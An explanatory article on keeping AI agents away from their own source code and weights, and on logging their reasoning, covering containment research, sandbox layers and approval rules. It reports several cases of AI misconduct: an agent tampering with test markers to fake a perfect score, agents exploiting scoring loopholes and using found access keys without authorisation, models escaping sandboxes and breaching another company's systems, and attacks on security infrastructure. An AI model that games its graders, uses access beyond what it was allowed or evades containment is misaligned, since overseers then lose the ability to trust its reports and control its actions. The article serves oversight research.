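# Restricting AI systems' access to their own source code and logging their reasoning

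## The two measures and the parts of an AI system they concern

Researchers and legal scholars propose restricting an AI system's access to its own source code and logging its reasoning as two ways to keep it under human oversight. The first measure prevents the system from reading or altering the programs that make it work. The concern is that a system able to rewrite itself could remove the checks its developers placed on it, or change so much that those checks no longer fit. The second measure keeps a complete record, in words a person can follow, of what the system does, what it writes and how it reasons, because people cannot check these things without a readable record.

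Each measure depends partly on the other. A log is of little use if the system it covers can edit it, and a rule against a system changing itself is hard to enforce when nobody can see what has changed. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an essay on the legal duties of company directors, mentions a case in which both measures fail because a system's changes to itself have begun to erase its logs.

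### The parts of a coding agent

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to repair faults in its billing program. An agent is a system that can take many actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. The company's agent has several parts, which come from different sources.

The oldest part is the training code, which a developer runs long before the billing company sees the agent. It feeds a model text and tasks, scores the output and uses the scores to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. There are billions of weights, none written by a person, and they determine most of how the model behaves. A separate and much smaller program loads the weights and does the arithmetic that turns incoming text into outgoing text. The model does nothing else, so it cannot open a file on its own.

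The rest of the system is the scaffold, which some developers call a harness. It is an ordinary program wrapped around the model. When a fault report arrives, the scaffold combines the agent's instructions (what its job is and what it must leave alone), its memory files (notes it saved in earlier sessions) and the report into one long text, which it passes to the model. The model writes some working, perhaps that the rounding error probably comes from the tax module and that it should look there first. Then it writes a request to open a file. The scaffold checks whether the agent has permission, opens the file, adds the contents to the text and runs the model again. After dozens of these rounds, the agent hands in a repaired file.

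A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before giving an answer or taking an action. A log is a time-ordered record of inputs, outputs, chain of thought, actions and messages. A monitor is a person or system that examines the log for signs of misconduct, and is now usually another AI model.

"Source code" here means the programs that train, run and surround the model, including the training code and the scaffold. It excludes the weights, the instructions and the memory files. The instructions and memory files are plain text, but adding a line to either can change what the agent does later.

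### Why "its own source code" is ambiguous

Someone who demands that the billing agent have no access to its own source code might mean the scaffold, which runs on the company's machines, or the training code, which stays with the developer and which the agent does not encounter in its daily work. Quite often they seem to mean everything that makes the agent what it is, which is mostly the weights, and these are not source code.

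The difference matters because reading the code reveals little about behaviour. The program that runs the weights largely multiplies big tables of numbers, and the same program could run a model that repairs billing software or one that quietly damages it. The scaffold is more informative, since it shows which tools the agent has and which requests the checks refuse, but it doesn't show what the agent will request. That depends mostly on the weights, which are hard to interpret even when they are open to inspection. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, a survey of ideas for confining AI, noted that the internal processes of most neural networks are opaque to an outside observer.

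The phrase "own source code" fits an older picture of AI, in which a program's intelligence lies in its instructions and the program becomes more intelligent by rewriting them. This picture is partly true again for coding agents, but for a different reason. Stanford Law School points out that tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex let software firms of any size set up loops that maintain and extend the firms' own codebases. If the firm is an AI developer, the codebase an agent works on may well contain the agent's own scaffold or the training code for the next model.

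### Permission to read, to change and to replace

The term "access" is also ambiguous, because reading a part of the system, changing it and replacing it are separate permissions. The risks of each permission depend on the part. For the coding agent, they are roughly as follows.

| Part | Permission to read | Permission to change | Permission to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The agent learns which actions the checks catch | It can loosen or delete a check | It can run under a program that has no checks |
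| Weights | It can copy them to another machine | It can retrain itself | It can put a different model in its own place |
| Training code | It learns what training rewards | It can tilt every later model | It can build a new model by its own method |
| Memory files | It recalls earlier sessions, as intended | It steers its own later behaviour | Little different from changing them |
| Instructions | It has to read them to work | It can widen its own task | Little different from changing them |

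Letting an AI system read its own memory and instructions is routine, but letting it read its weights is a serious matter because whoever can read a file can copy it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a two-day workshop of 20 experts to propose four safeguards. One is to have security strong enough to stop AI systems from stealing their own software, including the weights, in place before AI agents can dramatically speed up the growth of catastrophic capabilities.

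Reading the scaffold poses a different problem, because a system may learn from it how to behave just well enough to pass its checks. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) discussed this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability in all areas. They proposed tripwires, automatic checks that shut the system down when it misbehaves. They wrote that an AGI should not be able to remove its tripwires or inspect them in detail, even if it may examine the rest of itself. The follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), uses security boundaries inside the containment system to prevent both.

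Changing code also has two stages, drafting a revision and putting it into use. If a person must approve each revision before it runs, an agent's drafts have no effect on its scaffold until they are approved. This is why Stanford Law School's list of design choices that make a system ungovernable includes letting a model promote its own code changes into production without a second party's consent.

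People most easily overlook the permission for a system to replace itself. Self-modification, strictly defined, is a change that a system makes to its own weights, scaffold or training process. An agent that writes and launches the training run for a new model may not have changed itself, but the new model, its successor system, can take over its work without any of the old restrictions. A ban on self-modification that doesn't cover successors therefore leaves open a major way around those restrictions.

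An agent that tries something else after a failed test is correcting its actions, not modifying itself, because its architecture, training rules and learning procedures stay as engineers fixed them. A Stanford Law School essay reserves the term recursive self-improvement for systems that durably modify the mechanisms that produce their intelligence, whose ability to do so compounds from one round to the next, and over which people have only limited control. Its everyday example of a possible case is a logistics company's routing agent that rewrites its own scheduling code overnight. Memory files are hard to classify in this scheme because they carry changes in behaviour forward without changing the mechanism.

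### From machines that design machines to the confinement of AI

Self-improvement looks dangerous because of an argument about machines designing their own replacements. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could do the same. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

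Good expected this machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones on principles he declined to guess. His reasoning doesn't require a machine to have access to its own code, since it could set off the intelligence explosion by designing another machine without ever seeing that code. It does require machines to keep designing better designers without the gains running out, which the definition alone cannot establish. Sixty years later, Clymer and colleagues still called such feedback loops speculative and acknowledged that AI might never be able to improve rapidly with little computing power and little human help.

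Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which quotes Good at length, rejects locking the machine up as a response to a possible intelligence explosion, an approach the engineer Eric Drexler had defended. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, so that the prisoner gets through a year of thought in about half a minute of their time. He had little doubt that over some years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also rejected building strict rules into the machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly inferior to machines without them, and competition would favour the dangerous ones.

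A small literature on confinement grew up around this dispute. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) defined the confinement problem and proposed a protocol that he hoped might delay the harm. He had taken up the question from the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites this verdict with approval. Informal experiments gave the pessimism some support. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in conversation with people playing its gatekeepers, and talked some of them into releasing him although they stood to lose money by it. Babcock and colleagues report that others repeated the result. These experiments show that people are a weak point in any box, but they did not test restrictions on access to code.

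*On Controllability of AI* also recounts a mathematical argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure Harm(R, D) can decide, for every program R and every input D, whether running R on D will harm people. If a harmful act is attached to the end of any program, a procedure that could decide whether the combination does harm could also decide whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that for all programs. The proof rules out a universal harm detector, but it doesn't rule out particular restrictions on particular systems. A developer dealing with one agent can refuse it access to a file without first predicting what it would do with the file.

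Babcock and colleagues, who studied confinement in practice, conceded that every mechanism they examined had flaws. They proposed layering several mechanisms and adding detectors to catch an attempt to breach one layer before the system gets through the next. They called confinement light if it is about as much trouble as using a software library, medium if it noticeably reduces performance or ease of development, and heavy if it severely hinders the work. They thought light confinement was enough for the research of 2016 but expected it to fall short for systems with a demonstrated ability to improve themselves.

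### Bans, approvals and the 2024 red line

Later proposals focused on limiting self-improvement rather than strengthening the box around the system. Turchin called preventing unlimited self-improvement the main means of confinement. He compared this to a nuclear power plant, whose operators keep the chain reaction steady because no building could contain a runaway one. He pointed out that a system that is not yet superintelligent could improve in secret only by methods that are both simple enough for it to invent and invisible from outside. Building a model of itself, for instance, would more than double its use of computing power, which observers could notice. Close monitoring therefore strengthens the restriction by leaving fewer methods that would go unnoticed.

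A forum essay, *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, describes the same aim in terms of control engineering. An open-loop system carries out a plan without using the results to revise it, so someone else has to improve it. A closed-loop system uses its results as input and can improve by itself. The essayist would restrict AI that can modify its behaviour without a training process involving a person, most likely through a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. The essayist guesses, without giving a derivation, that this would make the world perhaps 20% safer.

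The essay acknowledges that two open-loop systems can form a closed one when joined. It also acknowledges that a language model with fixed weights may look open-loop but still change its behaviour through its memory, as the billing agent does. One reader replied that factories have used closed-loop controllers, some with neural networks in them, since the mid-1990s, so a general rule would cover a lot of harmless machinery. That seems right, and it suggests that a workable rule has to name the parts a system may not alter, rather than restrict all feedback.

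The best-known rule of this kind comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS issued its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) at a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", the statement says that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers both exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

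The wording covers successor systems, which a ban on self-modification alone would not. It concerns what a system is able to do, so a developer cannot comply merely by telling the system to refrain. The words "and assistance" mean that people must take part in the work as well as approve it. With that approval and assistance, the sentence permits replication and improvement. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, omits the approval clause and describes the scientists as advocating a prohibition on developing systems that can autonomously replicate or improve. The original sentence also does not mention source code, so a system could read all of its own code without violating it.

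How much the line demands depends on what counts as approval. A year later, Clymer and colleagues observed that the criteria for meaningful human approval remained unclear. A person who approves a thousand changes a day without examining them closely has still approved them in some sense. Clymer and colleagues asked that developers thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe, even as agents take over the work. The Beijing signatories had also put the burden of proof on developers, and IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* says developers owe that proof to their domestic authorities.

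These proposals prohibit less than summaries of them usually suggest. The flat bans apply to particular parts of a system. Babcock and colleagues would never let an AGI control its logs, remove its tripwires or rewrite its hardware's firmware. For the system as a whole, the Beijing signatories and Stanford Law School ask for human approval, and the closed-loop essay takes a similar position. None of the proposals would deny a system all read access to its own source code.

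### Who asks for readable records, and why

The demand for records has more than one origin, and what a good record looks like depends on its purpose.

Turchin wants to detect an AI system's "treacherous turn" as it happens. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the point at which an AI begins to work against its owners. Turchin reasons that a system cannot conceal its thoughts before it has formed the intention to conceal them, so the intention itself must be visible for a short time, perhaps only a millisecond. He therefore prefers designs whose thoughts are explicit and readable from outside. A chain of thought seems to meet this requirement, provided that it reflects what actually drives the model. Clymer and colleagues also want live detection, but of actions. They think developers should have tools that detect when an internal agent starts an unauthorised training run or otherwise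 grossly misuses computing power. A record used for live detection has to reach a monitor quickly, but it can have gaps elsewhere.

For investigations after the event, Babcock and colleagues ask that a programmer who inspects an AGI's state see the computation that took place, rather than what the AGI chose to display. They also ask for reproducibility, so that researchers can rerun the system on the same inputs, get the same result and study the fault. They think that past a certain level of intelligence, people should handle even log files with great care, because whatever a system writes for people to read is also a way of influencing them.

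Legal accountability is the newest of the purposes. Stanford Law School bases its argument on Delaware law, under which company directors can face liability for failing to set up any system that would bring serious risks to the board's attention. If an AI system modifies itself and no unalterable log survives, nobody can trace an output back to a decision and a responsible person, and management has nothing to report. The essay recommends three controls on self-improving systems: human approval before sensitive actions, isolation, and logs that no one can alter afterwards. It also recommends that directors ask management about both measures: whether the system can alter its own code or training procedures without human review of each material change, and whether the company could reconstruct those changes from its logs. It is uncertain whether the answer would expose directors to liability,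 because plaintiffs would have to show bad faith, and no court has yet held that the safety of self-improving AI is a mission-critical risk that a board must have a system to monitor.

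## How a system is kept from reading or changing its own code

Developers keep an AI system away from its own code with permissions, separate machines, closed networks and required approval from a second person, the same tools that banks and hospitals use to keep staff out of files that don't concern them. These tools work whether or not the system follows its instructions. Each usually relies on another program being free of faults or on a person having set it up correctly, so developers combine several of them, as Babcock and colleagues recommended in 2016.

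### Six layers between an agent and its code

The innermost layer is the file system. For every file, the operating system records which accounts may read, write to or run it, and checks that record at each attempt. If the billing agent's account has no write permission on the scaffold's files, its request to edit them fails however it is worded. Developers usually also put the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off working area with its own set of files, where they can make files read-only or leave them out. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models improve the scaffolds of other agents, uses all of these methods. The improving agent may read results from practice tasks, but it can write only to the scaffold and its own workbench. Each trial runs on a fixed copy of the scaffold, and the final test data never enter the sandbox.

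File permissions stop direct tampering, whereas a check on the agent's behaviour may discover it only later. This protection depends on the operating system having no flaw that lets a program raise its own privileges, and on the agent being unable to edit the list of permissions. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of agents that rewrite their scaffolds, therefore recommends that no new version of a scaffold give itself wider access to files, networks or other programs than the version it came from.

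Most agents also run on a different machine from their weights. The scaffold sends text to a server that the developer runs, and the server runs the model and sends text back. The interface has no operation for reading or changing weights, and even an agent in full control of its own machine would find no weights there to copy or retrain. This arrangement assumes that the agent cannot reach the server by another route. That assumption is safer at the billing company than inside an AI laboratory, where agents may work on the networks that connect the training machines. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) summarises a five-level scale that Nevo and colleagues drew up for protecting weights. From the second level up, weights stay on servers and off personal devices. At the top two levels, the model runs inside a confidential computing environment, which is hardware meant to shield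 data even from the rest of the machine.

Training saves a model's weights at intervals in files called checkpoints. If these files are encrypted, someone who copies them can't read the weights without also getting the key, so the key has to be kept out of their reach. Encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model is in use, because the server has to decrypt them to run it, and it doesn't prevent anyone with write access from deleting a checkpoint.

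Network isolation limits where an agent can send data and what it can fetch. It stops an agent from copying files to an outside machine, downloading a program that lacks the usual checks, or starting a second copy of itself elsewhere. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents on senior engineers' work, the agent's container can reach only the server that runs its model. Most working agents need access to more addresses than that. Each additional address is a possible route around the restriction, and the isolation holds only if none of the permitted services forwards traffic elsewhere.

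An agent can also use a service without holding the password. A program outside the sandbox adds the password to each request after the request leaves the sandbox, and the agent sees only the reply. Someone who takes over the sandbox then finds no credentials to steal. The agent can still misuse the service through requests that the outside program allows, so that program has to check what each request would do. This protection also fails if a developer leaves a key in a settings file that the agent can read.

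The last layer is human approval of each change before it takes effect. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a stricter form, in which several people must approve code before it is merged into the deployed branch, so that one careless or deceived reviewer can't let a bad change through alone. Human approval assumes that reviewers understand what they approve, which becomes harder as agents write more of the code.

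### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a barrier

A model usually complies when a developer tells it not to edit its scaffold, but that instruction is only part of the text the model works from. If the model writes a request to edit the scaffold anyway, the instruction won't stop the scaffold from carrying it out. A file permission can block the edit after the model has requested it and before the file changes.

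*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) distinguishes instructions from enforcement for agents that write programs for graphics processors. The system instructs the agents not to cheat but relies on a separate program for enforcement. That program inspects each piece of code before it runs, and code that fails the inspection can never become the agent's best result.

Training has made models much better at obeying their instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99% of simulated attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. It also withstood 99.79% of attacks through malicious instructions planted in outside material, up from 96.23%. At that rate, about two in every thousand such attacks still succeed, and a widely used agent may face a great many. A file permission, by contrast, works every time until someone finds a flaw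 in it, after which it fails every time until the flaw is fixed.

OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure when their assigned task was extremely hard. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned in a later revision of the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

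### Guillotine: separate hardware for the model and its supervisor

Cloud companies run many customers' programs on one machine and use a program called a hypervisor to keep them apart. Mickens and colleagues think ordinary hypervisors are too weak to contain a hostile AI. The hypervisor shares processor cores with the programs it supervises, and each can leave traces in a core's internal memory that leak to the other. A model might use these traces to learn how its sandbox works and then how to escape it.

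Mickens and colleagues propose dividing the hardware into model cores, which run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores, which run only the supervising software. The hypervisor cores have their own memory, to which the model cores have no physical connection. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and alter its state, advance it one instruction at a time or cut its power, but a model core has no such control over a hypervisor core. The hypervisor core also locks the model core's memory so that the model cannot add or rewrite executable pages, the blocks of memory that a processor will run as instructions. They intend this lock to prevent a model from improving itself by injecting new code while it runs. The lock covers only machine code, and an interpreter, the kind of program that runs Python scripts, reads its scripts as data, so a developer would also have to keep interpreters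 off the model cores.

The model reaches networks, storage and even graphics processors only through channels called ports. It writes a request into a strip of shared memory, and a hypervisor core examines the request and communicates with the device on the model's behalf. Because all traffic passes through the hypervisor, it can also log the model's inputs, outputs and intermediate states in a record the model cannot access.

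Guillotine has six levels of isolation, ranging from normal operation to destroying the site by fire, flood or similar means. The levels in between include closing all ports while the machine stays on for inspection, and cutting the cables. The supervising software can tighten the isolation but never loosen it. Of seven administrators, three must agree to tighten it and five to loosen it. The five-person requirement addresses the weakness that Yudkowsky's gatekeeper games exposed, since a persuasive model would have to win over five people instead of one.

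Guillotine is only a design. It covers only models that have finished training, and it depends on a misbehaviour detector whose workings Mickens and colleagues leave open. They accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, and they want regulators to require it for the riskiest models and to reduce the legal liability of companies that use it. Most of the proposals in the previous section restrict changes, while Guillotine would also stop the model's cores from reading the memory that holds executable code or weights.

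### The controls OpenAI placed around Astra

The measures OpenAI took while developing Astra are more conventional and also apply during training. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its risk framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI listed isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

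OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave more detail. Any workload that runs model-written code now needs a stronger sandbox, as does software that processes a model's output if that output could compromise it. OpenAI designed the network controls so that one break-in does not by itself give access to the internet or the company's other networks. By the release on 3 September, the company had added encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, and a period of restricted use before Astra models could work more widely inside the company as coding agents.

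OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions "stricter isolation" and "checkpoint encryption" but describes neither, so it is unclear who holds the keys or whether the weights are protected while the model runs. OpenAI presented these controls as protection against cyberattack and unauthorised actions, not against self-modification. They still restrict self-modification, because an agent that cannot leave its sandbox or open a checkpoint cannot alter the weights stored in it.

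Astra's test results are a strong reason not to trust any single layer. In expert-led tests that OpenAI described on 1 September, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the machine underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary account to root, the account that can override file permissions. The innermost layer depends on programs being unable to do this. With a model as skilled as Astra, that holds only as long as the operating system has no flaw the model can find.

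### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that rewrote its scaffold

Some researchers deliberately give a system write access to part of its own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that improves by editing its own scaffold. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the researchers tested the changes instead.

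The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one simple agent. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then takes a coding test, and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The underlying model stays frozen throughout, and the agents can only send it requests through its provider's interface. They also cannot access the program that maintains the archive and picks the parents.

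After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench Verified result is now of historical interest, since OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The gains came from simple improvements, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. They also carried over to another model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the evolved scaffold solved 59.5% of tasks and the starting scaffold 19.0%. A system's measured ability can therefore change a great deal even when the barrier around its weights is never breached.

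A second experiment concerned a fault in the underlying model, which sometimes wrote out the results of software tests that had never run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of the project, explains that the agent later read these invented results as part of its context and believed its changes had been tested. The researchers had the scaffold add markers whenever a tool actually ran, so that a checking program could detect fabricated results. They then had the system try to reduce the fabrication, with a top score of 2. One version legitimately scored 1.67. Another scored 2 after only two modifications, without solving the problem, by interfering with the markers it had been told to leave alone.

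The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agent, which helped, since Zhang and colleagues found such cheating more frequent when the agent could see it. But the code that wrote the markers was part of the scaffold, which the agent was free to edit, so hiding the checking program did not protect the evidence it relied on. This could have happened without any intention to deceive, because the search favours edits that score well, whatever led the model to write them. The researchers caught this case because the archive preserves every change.

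A system must not be able to edit the code that records its conduct or the code that grades it. Later work treats this as a rule. *Harmony Harness* (2026) points out that any scaffold able to write to the files that score it can alter its own grader, and that the code of a system it uses for comparison contains nothing to prevent this. Its own program saves a copy of the scoring files before each editing step and restores them afterwards, which undoes any changes made to them. The program behind *sudo L7* takes the grade directly from the grader's output, never from a file the agent could have modified, and checks that the grader is still the released version. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* extends the rule to permissions and audit logs.

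### The Infinity Machine: a locked kernel and an editable genome

In *Infinity Machine*, the independent researcher Ganesan (2026) built a research agent around this separation. The editable part, called the genome, holds the prompts, tools, skills and accumulated advice, along with the procedure of the "meta agent" that proposes changes to them. The locked part, called the kernel, holds the scoring programs, hidden test data, budget, version history and rules for accepting changes. Anything that would let the agent alter its own grade belongs in the kernel. The kernel also records the agent's tool calls directly instead of relying on the agent's report of them, which closes the gap that the Darwin Gödel Machine left open.

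Agents work in fresh containers with a read-only system, and the network is off by default. The containers never include the kernel's code, the scoring programs, the hidden data or any credentials. When the meta agent proposes a change to the genome, the kernel first confirms that the change touches at most 12 files and leaves every kernel file byte-for-byte identical. It then compares the old and new versions on two sets of tasks, one of them held out. The new version may score at most 0.03 lower on either set and cost at most 1.5 times as much to run.

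A person must review any gain of more than 0.3 before it takes effect. A self-improving system is meant to produce large gains, but a broken grader or a successful cheat would also produce a sudden one, as the perfect score in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment showed.

The rule has not been needed so far. The kernel has graded only one self-written change, four lines of advice that the system drew from its earlier runs. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the other, but the cost roughly doubled, so the kernel rejected the change. Every discovery that Ganesan reports therefore came from the original genome, and he made the most important changes by hand. This is very weak evidence that the gate can contain a system that does improve itself.

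Locking the grader did not stop agents in the project from exploiting lenient rules. Four times, they found ways to score well without doing what the task intended, usually within one round. They did not need to alter any scoring code, because Ganesan's rules already rewarded the wrong thing. In two cases, the agents described the loophole in their notes or reports before he noticed it in the scores. He saw no attempt to leave a sandbox or read the hidden data, though he did not search the records systematically.

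He also ran the system three times with automatic checks instead of human approval. The kernel tried each new scoring program on known cases, a second agent attacked the program, and a third agent later verified the final answer without seeing the program. These checks caught one out-of-date record. They also passed a task that gave worse answers higher scores, because they tested only whether the program accepted valid answers, not whether it ranked them in the right order.

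### Misconfiguration and shared services

Barriers often fail because someone misconfigured a setting or because two supposedly separate parts share a resource. In the Infinity Machine, two jobs that started in the same second used the same directory. Ganesan cancelled both and added a random suffix to later session names. The agents in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* write programs, and the system compares their results with those of a reference program. Earlier researchers had found that the reference program could leave its answers in the graphics processor's memory, where a program under test could read them, so the system now isolates those outputs.

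An agent with write access to its scaffold can also introduce a bad setting itself. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* cites work in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules into its scaffold that switched off security checks during later, harmless tasks. Each of those edits could fall within the agent's permissions. Blocking access to the grader would not have prevented them, but a fixed, externally set limit on the agent's permissions could have contained the damage.

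In large organisations, the shared resource is more often a service, such as a store of software packages that hundreds of sandboxes use. Even if each sandbox is closed, the service may be reachable from inside it and may have wider access than the sandbox has. After agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out of their isolation and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment. It also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account always has but only occasionally needs.

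Developers sometimes switch safeguards off for testing. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's production safeguards were off during the July incident as part of its testing procedure. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes they would have prevented the breach. The procedure is reasonable, because a developer can't measure what a model can do while safeguards make it refuse. But it leaves isolation as the only protection during the tests that bring out a model's most dangerous skills.

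Reading the design won't reveal errors of this kind, because the design itself may be sound. OpenAI had to review its paused workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and it is now building automated tests in which its own models continuously attack the boundaries. The program behind *sudo L7* runs a smaller check of this sort on every attempt, recording signs such as altered system packages or a grade file that exists before grading begins.

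## What a system can change without access to its code

Even if all the barriers described so far hold perfectly, they guarantee only that the weights and scaffold of this particular copy cannot change outside the approved process.

If a model's weights stay fixed, it assigns the same probabilities to its possible outputs whenever it receives the same input text, so earlier test results on that input still hold. But restricting a system's access to its own code does not fix the input, which for an agent includes its notes, its files and whatever it has just looked up. Nor does it prevent anyone from making a second model with different weights. The restriction therefore does not guarantee that the system cannot become more capable or behave differently, although people often want that guarantee from it.

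The stronger claim fails even if the system does nothing to cause a change. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a system can become more capable while its base model stays the same. One is to use more computing power on each task. With a technique of this kind, an open model with about 4 billion weights matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Another is to give the model something its developer never had, such as classified data or specialised equipment. A company that lets its billing agent work on a fault for ten hours instead of one, or connects it to a confidential database, may get a more capable agent without changing any protected file.

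### A successor needs no access to the original

An agent that can write software can write a replacement for itself without seeing its own code. The usual reply is that developers can separately ration and monitor the computing power, data and time a replacement needs, though the strength of this reply depends on the replacement.

The easiest successor for a system to build is a new scaffold around the same model. Coding agents write such programs every day, and a new scaffold may omit the old one's checks. All of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements came from changes to its scaffold. Building a scaffold involves no training run, so monitoring the training machines would not detect it. The developer can control this at the server that runs the model by refusing requests from any scaffold it has not approved.

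Training an existing model further takes more resources, though not many if the aim is modest. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small open model that had only learned to predict text, one high-end graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. Each agent had to raise the model's score on one benchmark, using any training method it chose. Across four models and seven benchmarks, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions the models' makers had trained for general use averaged 51.1%.

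Those official versions typically take thousands of processor hours, so the agents achieved a lot with little computing time. On one narrow task, an agent beat the official version by 89% to 67%. But some of the average gain may be superficial, because showing the untrained models a few worked examples brought them to 18.1%. The agents were improving quickly, from 9.9% for a model released in September 2025 to 23.2% for one released about five months later. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) then raised the score of a GPT-5.4 agent from 23.21 to 26.94 by giving it better tools for planning, training and record-keeping. All these agents are now several releases old.

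The processor time for one of these attempts cost about $30 at most, so limits on computing power won't stop an agent from building a small specialist. They are much more effective against a frontier successor because, as Goemans and colleagues point out, only a few companies can afford the training runs. Even the later stages of training are slow. *Athanor* (2026), which describes a system for automating them, reports that testing one idea can take hours of processor time and often ends in failure. A frontier-scale run is hard to hide from whoever owns the machines, except at an AI laboratory whose agents already have processor time for legitimate research. There, someone has to tell an unauthorised run from the authorised ones.

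Resource limits also need separate enforcement. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* downloaded finished models instead of training the one they had, and some used access keys they found to generate training data without authorisation. Rank and colleagues concluded that such agents need careful sandboxing.

Another response is to make the system unwilling to build an unsafe successor. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses guarantees that the United States might give other countries about its AI, says that system n would have to refuse to help create system n+1 unless n+1 included the same guarantee, and so on for each later system. Developers already find it hard to steer one system reliably, and steering a line of successors is presumably harder. A guarantee that survives every later round of development would also be hard to correct if it turned out to be badly chosen. Control over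 computing power avoids this problem because people can loosen it later.

### Systems that change each other

A rule against self-modification doesn't stop a system from modifying other systems. Suppose the billing company also runs an agent that maintains its internal tools. If each agent may edit the other's scaffold, together they can rewrite both scaffolds without either agent modifying itself. This is an example of how two open-loop systems can combine into a closed-loop one, as *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* points out.

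The remedy is to extend the ban to the whole group, so that no agent may write to another agent's scaffold, weights or training code without a person's approval. File permissions make this fairly easy to check. An administrator can draw an arrow from each agent to every agent whose files it can alter, then look for loops.

Influence that doesn't require file access is harder to trace. One agent's report may become another's instructions, or one model may grade the answers another trains on. Cutting all these links would end most useful cooperation between agents. A reader of the closed-loop essay suggested a narrower test, which counts a loop as closed only if an evaluation of earlier outputs against some objective comes back as input. By that test, a model that only rereads its own text is not in a closed loop, but two agents are if they grade each other's outputs and those grades shape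 their next versions. This test seems better because a system needs the grades to improve in a particular direction.

### Notes, memories and saved tools

Memory changes an agent's behaviour more directly. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the output of an agent with memory as y = π_θ([x; M(x)]), where M(x) stands for the stored notes the agent retrieves for task x. The weights θ stay fixed while M grows.

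Researchers let agents built on seven models collect notes from harmless tasks only, then tested the agents on harmful requests. All seven became less safe. On a set of web-browsing tests, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 17% and 38%, so longer inputs were not the cause. The notes described how to get things done and almost never when to decline, which made the agents more likely to act. Retrieving more notes strengthened the effect, even though each was harmless by itself.

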